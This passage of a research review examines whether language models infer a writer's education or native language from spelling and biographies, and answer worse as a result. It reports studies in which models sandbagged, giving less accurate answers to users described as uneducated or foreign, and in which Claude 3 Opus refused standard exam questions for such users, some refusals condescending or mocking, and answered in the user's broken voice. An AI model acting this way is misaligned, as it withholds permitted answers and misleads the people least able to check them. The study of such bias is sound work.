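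Poor names may matter more when the model has to learn from the code. *What Makes In-Context Examples Effective for Code Generation?* (2025) found that removing descriptive variable names from the example programs in a prompt could lower performance by up to 30 percentage points, while the layout of the code mattered much less. Lost information explains this difference better than signs of a careless programmer do, because untidy layout looks at least as careless as bad names but doesn't hide what the program does.

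No published experiment seems to have tested whether current models write more bugs in the next function when working code combines misspelled comments, careless names and messy formatting. Such an experiment would come much closer to testing author inference than swapping an operator does.

### Base and chat models

In tests by Zhao and colleagues, chat models lost at least as many points to typos as their base versions did. The tests scored whether answers were right, so the scores would not show whether a base model continued a misspelled prompt in equally bad English. No published comparison seems to give a base model and its chat version the same misspelled text and count the errors in what they write next.

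The closest substitute for direct evidence is Zheng and colleagues' work on correctly spelled text split into unusual tokens. Base models treated this text as misspelled and answered with misspellings. To find out why chat training stops this, the researchers trained a small Llama base model on instructions and responses, varying the template, the fixed markers that show where the user's message ends and the reply begins.

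With the usual chat template, the model's replies scored 0.79 for spelling. Simple "Question" and "Answer" labels also worked. When the researchers joined each instruction and response without markers, the model's output became incoherent and the score fell to 0.07. Adding markers to ordinary text without instructions produced a score of only 0.18.

The model therefore needed both examples of good replies and a clear boundary between the prompt and the reply. This may be because it had learned to treat the text after the boundary as the work of a different writer, who spells properly even when the prompt doesn't. Code completion often has no such boundary, because the model's first line follows directly from the programmer's last. Chat training may therefore do more to keep poor writing out of a reply to a misspelled question than out of the next line of a badly written file.

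## Do models judge the writer, and answer worse when they think less of them?

Language models can pick up clues about who is writing, and some have given worse answers when a biography described the user as uneducated or foreign. But no published experiment seems to have shown that bad spelling leads to worse answers by changing the model's estimate of the writer.

Author inference and user adaptation both depend on three claims:

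- The model detects something about the writer, such as little schooling, from the way they write.
- It gives worse answers to people with that trait.
- When a badly written prompt gets a worse answer, the detected trait is the reason.

The last claim doesn't follow from the other two. A model might identify the writer of "my dad takes warfrin" as careless, and might also give poor answers to people who say they left school at 12. It could still get the warfarin question wrong only because it misread the drug's name.

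### What a model can tell about the writer

Reusens and colleagues cite 2023 work by Staab and colleagues as evidence that language models can infer demographic information about people from their writing. In the study by Reusens and colleagues, GPT models could point to grammatical errors as signs of a non-native writer. But asking a model about the writer may prompt a judgement it would not otherwise have made, so other researchers look for the judgement inside the model.

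In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of a user's education in the internal state of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model. They had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat invent 4,500 conversations with users who had some schooling, a high-school education or a college education. After the user's last message, they added the start of a sentence in which the chatbot would state the user's education level. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict that level from the model's internal state at that point. The best probe was right 96% of the time on conversations held back from training.

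It isn't clear what the probe detected. GPT-4 couldn't reliably identify a user's education from the same conversations unless the user stated it. The probe may have relied on such statements, on the topics, or on stereotyped ways the two models play an uneducated person. The researchers did not vary spelling or grammar separately.

Chen and colleagues also tested the probes on 19 real people. After six turns of conversation, the probes were right 78% of the time, averaged over age, gender and education. But all 19 had at least a college degree, so a probe that always guessed "college" would have scored 100% on education.

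Models also infer traits from the content of a message. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used simulated users who wrote from the same templates but mentioned different foods, drinks, hobbies and personality traits. It trained probes to predict the user's traits from the internal states of three open chat models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. For Gemma 2, the probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations about stereotypically Asian interests, compared with 7.4% of conversations about neutral ones. Yet when the user asked a direct question such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in no more than 2% of their answers. Asking a model about the user can therefore miss an inference that is present in its internal state.

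Probes can also miss inferences. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how a model would answer multiple-choice questions about the user. On a scale where 1 is perfect, probes trained on prompts with explicit clues about the user scored 0.98 or 0.99 on such prompts but only 0.39 to 0.43 on ordinary conversations. Probes trained on ordinary conversations scored about 0.7 on them. A probe trained on explicit statements such as "I left school at 12" may therefore miss what a model infers from a misspelling such as "warfrin".

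Dialect is another possible clue. *Disentangling Writing-Style Bias in LLMs* cites a 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues on bias in language models' judgements of dialect, but also points out that a typo alone doesn't identify anyone's race, gender or first language. The shorter, warmer answers it found for misspelled prompts could reflect a changed estimate of the user, but the researchers measured only the answers.

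There is good evidence that models infer traits from what people say, and some evidence that they infer them from grammar. No study seems to have changed only the spelling and then checked whether the model's internal estimate of the writer changed.

### Users with a biography

Experiments on whether models give worse answers to some people usually put a short biography of the user before the question. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez and colleagues used biographies that described the user as either "very educated" or "very uneducated". They reported sandbagging on TruthfulQA questions, meaning that models endorsed more misconceptions when the user seemed less educated.

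In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) point out that this experiment used a single set of questions, did not cover publicly available models and reported no scores for prompts without a biography. They ran a larger test on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 (8B), using 817 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions. As a control, they asked the same questions with no biography.

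On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than in the control. On SciQ, Claude was clearly less accurate for less educated users, while GPT-4's small drops were not statistically significant. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

The questions stayed in standard English, so the models can't have lost accuracy by misreading typos or poor grammar in them. That makes this better evidence that models judge the user than a typical typo test. But some of the loss could come from adding any biography to the prompt, since irrelevant text can distract a model.

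### Were the biographies in broken English?

Three of the four main examples are written in nonstandard English. The less educated American says, "I didn't get much schoolin', so my talkin' ain't always proper." The less educated Russian comes "from small village" and speaks English "but not fancy, yes?" The highly educated non-native speaker, an astrophysicist with a doctorate, also writes broken English. Only the highly educated American, a neuroscientist, writes standard English.

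The main comparison therefore changes both the user's stated education and their writing. The models could have been reacting to the dropped articles, the stated lack of schooling, the village or the fishing. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies they generated exaggerate stereotypes, which may have inflated the results.

They also ran a better-controlled test with two pairs of biographies, one pair describing an American and the other an Iranian. Within each pair, the biographies differed in education but had very similar language and identical hobbies. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

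| Model and questions | No biography | American, high education | American, low education | Iranian, high education | Iranian, low education |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.2% | 96.0% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2% | 76.5% | 74.1% | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6% | 94.1% | 91.7% | 94.8% | 69.3% |
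| Llama 3 (8B), TruthfulQA | 44.1% | 48.5% | 45.7% | 48.4% | 50.1% |
| Llama 3 (8B), SciQ | 88.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 77.0% | 66.0% |

When the language was matched, the user's education made almost no difference to GPT-4's scores. Its earlier loss on TruthfulQA may therefore have come from how the biographies were written, although their content differed too. In another experiment, with six different biographies of less educated users, GPT-4 scored 2 to 3 points lower on SciQ than in the control, so its results aren't entirely consistent.

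Claude did worse for the less educated user in both pairs, and the drop was much larger for the Iranian than for the American. The American's scores fell by about 2.4 points on each set of questions, while the Iranian's fell by 11 points on TruthfulQA and more than 25 on SciQ. The 2.4-point drops are less certain than the larger ones because the published significance tests compare each biography with the control, not with the more educated user of the same nationality.

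Llama's results don't follow education. On SciQ, it scored 7 points lower for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. With biographies based on those of real doctoral students, it scored 89% to 91%, slightly above the control. Something else in the matched biographies, perhaps the hobbies, must have lowered its science scores.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested Claude with a male and a female version of each doctoral student's biography, changing only the user's name. On TruthfulQA, Claude averaged 79.5% for the men and 77.4% for the women, a difference they report as statistically significant. Since the writing was the same, a trait that the model attributes to the user can evidently change its accuracy, at least by a couple of points.

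Claude also scored 81% to 82% on TruthfulQA for the Chinese doctoral students, compared with 78% in the control. This fits author inference, which predicts that a prompt from an apparent expert can improve the answer. But Claude scored below the control for Iranian doctoral students in the same field, so expertise can't alone explain the scores.

### Refusals and imitation

Much of Claude's loss for less educated foreigners came from refusing to answer. It refused 10.9% of their questions, compared with 3.61% in the control. It refused 3.01% of questions from less educated Americans and 3.77% from highly educated foreigners, so neither trait alone raised the refusal rate much. GPT-4 and Llama refused less than 2% of questions from every group.

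Refusals counted against accuracy. Claude's accuracy for less educated Iranian and Chinese users averaged about 11 points below the control in the published scores. Its refusal rate for less educated foreigners, a group that also includes the Russian user, rose by about 7 points. Even if Claude would have answered all of those questions correctly, the added refusals would explain only about two thirds of the loss, and the rest must come from wrong answers.

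Claude seemed to refuse for more than one reason. Some refusals described the question as too technical for someone with the user's background. This is a harmful form of user adaptation, since the model withheld an answer that it gave to other people. Other refusals treated the question as dangerous. For example, Claude declined to tell a less educated Iranian user which radioactive process nuclear power plants use, a standard exam question, on the grounds that it couldn't discuss nuclear weapons. That looks more like suspicion than a low opinion of the user's ability.

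Other replies fit author inference surprisingly well. Asked about investment and inflation, Claude 3 Opus replied in broken English, "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." It was writing as the user, including the user's supposed ignorance, instead of answering the user. A base model might do this with such a document, but Claude 3 Opus is a chat model. In another case, it correctly told the Russian user that the answer was a bar graph, copying his style of English but not his supposed ignorance.

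The researchers read Claude's refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of those to less educated users, compared with less than 1% of those to highly educated users. Several of the replies they published as examples do contain an answer. If they counted those replies as refusals, some of the lost accuracy reflects the form of the reply, as it did in several of the typo tests.

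The exaggerated biographies may also have prompted this play-acting. A long self-introduction in dialect, followed by an exam question, reads more like the start of a comic sketch than a normal request. A few typos in an ordinary message are much less likely to prompt it.

### A replication that found no difference

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, repeated the biography experiment with different questions and found no significant effect. In June 2024, they tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3 on 750 hand-picked questions, 150 from each of five sets covering common sense, arithmetic, science and other reasoning.

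Adding a biography lowered accuracy by an average of 1%, whether it described a highly or poorly educated user. Scores were 0.1% higher with the poorly educated user than with the highly educated one.

The two studies share two models, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 (8B), but differ in several ways that could explain the results:

| | Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Vaugrante and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
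| Questions | 1,817, on misconceptions and science facts | 750, on reasoning |
| Less educated users | American and foreign, some in dialect or broken English | American in the published example, in nearly standard English |
| Reply | One of the answer choices only | Any reasoning, then a marked final answer |
| Main comparison | No biography | No biography, and high against low education |

The choice of users probably matters most. The replication's published example of a poorly educated user is Leroy Jackson, an American from Memphis who left school after third grade. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found the largest losses for less educated foreigners. For the American in their matched pairs, Claude's score fell by only 2.4 points and GPT-4's by less than 1.

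The type of question may matter too. A model can sandbag by endorsing a misconception only when the question invites one, and an arithmetic problem rarely has a popular wrong answer. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Llama did worse for less educated users mainly on the TruthfulQA questions designed to exploit a model's weaknesses.

The reply format may also have kept the models' scores from dropping in the replication, because the models could reason before answering and the researchers checked by hand whether the final answer was right. In the published example, Llama 3 (8B) adopts Leroy's voice ("I'm a simple fella from Memphis, but I know my alphabet!") and then answers correctly, so a model can evidently imitate the user's speech without imitating a lack of knowledge.

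The replication was also too small to detect modest effects in a single model. If a model answers about 80% of questions correctly and there are 750 questions in each condition, a difference must reach about 4 points to be significant in a chi-square test, the kind Vaugrante and colleagues used. For all six models together, the threshold is about 1.7 points. If Claude alone lost 5 points, the average loss would be less than 1 point, and the combined test would probably not detect it. A test that compared each question's result with and without the biography would have been more sensitive.

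The replication is therefore good evidence against a large, general tendency to reason worse for users described as uneducated. It doesn't contradict the finding that Claude 3 Opus gave worse factual answers to less educated foreigners.

Neither study covers current models, and no one seems to have retested these biographies on the leading models of 2026. In the closest recent work, Liu and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.2 on questions in beginner's English. They changed the wording of the questions but did not describe the writer, so their results don't show how GPT-5.2 treats a user it takes to be uneducated.

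### Does the judgement cause the worse answer?

No published study seems to have run the most direct test, which would be to give a model a misspelled question, change its internal estimate of the writer without changing the text, and see whether the answer improves. Several studies have changed the estimate, but they didn't measure whether answers to badly written questions were correct.

Chen and colleagues pushed the estimate towards either "college" or "some schooling" by adding a fixed set of numbers to LLaMa2Chat's internal state. They tried this on 30 questions whose answers might reasonably depend on education. GPT-4 then compared each pair of answers and correctly identified the one for the more educated user every time. The model's estimate of the user's education can therefore change what it writes, but an answer that suits a less educated reader isn't necessarily worse.

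Some of the changes did affect facts. When a user asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its internal judgement of the user's economic status to low, it claimed that there were no direct flights. The question was the same both times, so at least one answer was wrong. This is the clearest published example of such a judgement leading to a factual contradiction, but it is a single example and concerns wealth rather than writing.

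Holmov and colleagues changed several such estimates more precisely. In their Llama model, pushing the internal state in the right direction changed the model's answers about the chosen trait 78% of the time, compared with 13% for a random push of the same size. They found that changing the user's apparent intent could change whether a model refused the same harmful request, which fits Claude's suspicious refusals. They don't report whether changing the user's apparent education affected the accuracy of ordinary answers.

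An experimenter could also tell the model that the bad speller is an expert, rather than altering the model's internal state. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study comes close to this with an astrophysicist who says in broken English that she has a doctorate. All three models were still less accurate on TruthfulQA for non-native speakers than in the control. But the astrophysicist also says that her English is poor, and the study had no version of her biography in correct English for comparison.

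Even if such a statement failed to help, the model's inferences about the writer could still be affecting its answers. Neplenbroek and colleagues had users state their gender and then mention interests associated with a different one. The probe for Llama then gave the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of cases. A model could likewise keep treating a bad speller as uneducated after being told otherwise.

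Reusens and colleagues came closest to separating the effect of the writing from the effect of the model's judgement of the writer. They labelled writers as "native" or "non-native", sometimes correctly and sometimes falsely. The table shows the results for all five models on tasks with an objective answer.

| Model | Native writer, "native" label | Non-native writer, "native" label | Native writer, "non-native" label | Non-native writer, "non-native" label |
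|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 84% | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 93% | 94% | 93% |
| Claude Haiku | 87% | 86% | 85% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88% | 87% | 63% | 63% |
| Qwen (7B) | 83% | 83% | 83% | 82% |

GPT-4o scored one point lower for non-native writers, whichever label they were given. If the gap came from a judgement about the writer, calling the writer a native speaker should have closed it. It didn't, which suggests that the wording of the prompts was responsible. But the gap was so small that the label could not have narrowed it much.

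The "non-native" label lowered the scores of Sonnet, Haiku and GPT-3.5, but mostly by changing the form of their replies. GPT-3.5, for example, tended to repeat the instructions. The label also describes the reader the model is writing for, so it tests how models adapt to a user more than what they infer about a writer.

### How large could the effect be?

The biography experiments give a rough idea of how much damage a judgement about education could do. If typos lower accuracy only by making the writer seem less educated, then

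loss from typos = rise in P(little education) × loss for a user with little education

With the matched American biographies, Claude 3 Opus scored 2.4 points lower when the user had little education. If typos raised the probability the model assigns to the writer having little education from 10% to 50%, the expected loss would be 0.4 × 2.4, or about 1 point. Raising that probability to 100% would increase the loss to only about 2.2 points. For GPT-4, the loss would be well under 1 point.

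A loss of 1 or 2 points is similar to what some small chat models lose when one word in ten has a typo, so a judgement about education could matter at ordinary error rates. It could not produce the 30 to 40 point losses caused by heavy misspelling. The estimate covers only education, and it assumes that a trait the model infers has no more effect than one the user states. None of the published biographies describes a careless person, although typos most obviously suggest carelessness.

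Broken grammar could have a larger effect, since it may suggest that the writer is a foreigner with little schooling, the kind of user for whom Claude's accuracy fell most. Reusens and colleagues' study can't show whether it does, because the writers in it were fluent.

An experimenter could test this directly by raising the model's estimate of the writer's education on misspelled questions and lowering it on clean ones. If a lower estimate leads to worse answers, the answers should improve in the first case and get worse in the second. But altering a model's internal state can itself make answers worse. When Neplenbroek and colleagues altered it strongly enough, the answers consisted only of the name of the user's demographic group. Changing the model's estimate of one trait can also change its estimates of others, as it did 37% of the time in Holmov and colleagues' Llama model. The experimenter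 would therefore need to compare each change with a random one of the same size, and to check that any drop in accuracy came from the estimate of education and not from the other traits.
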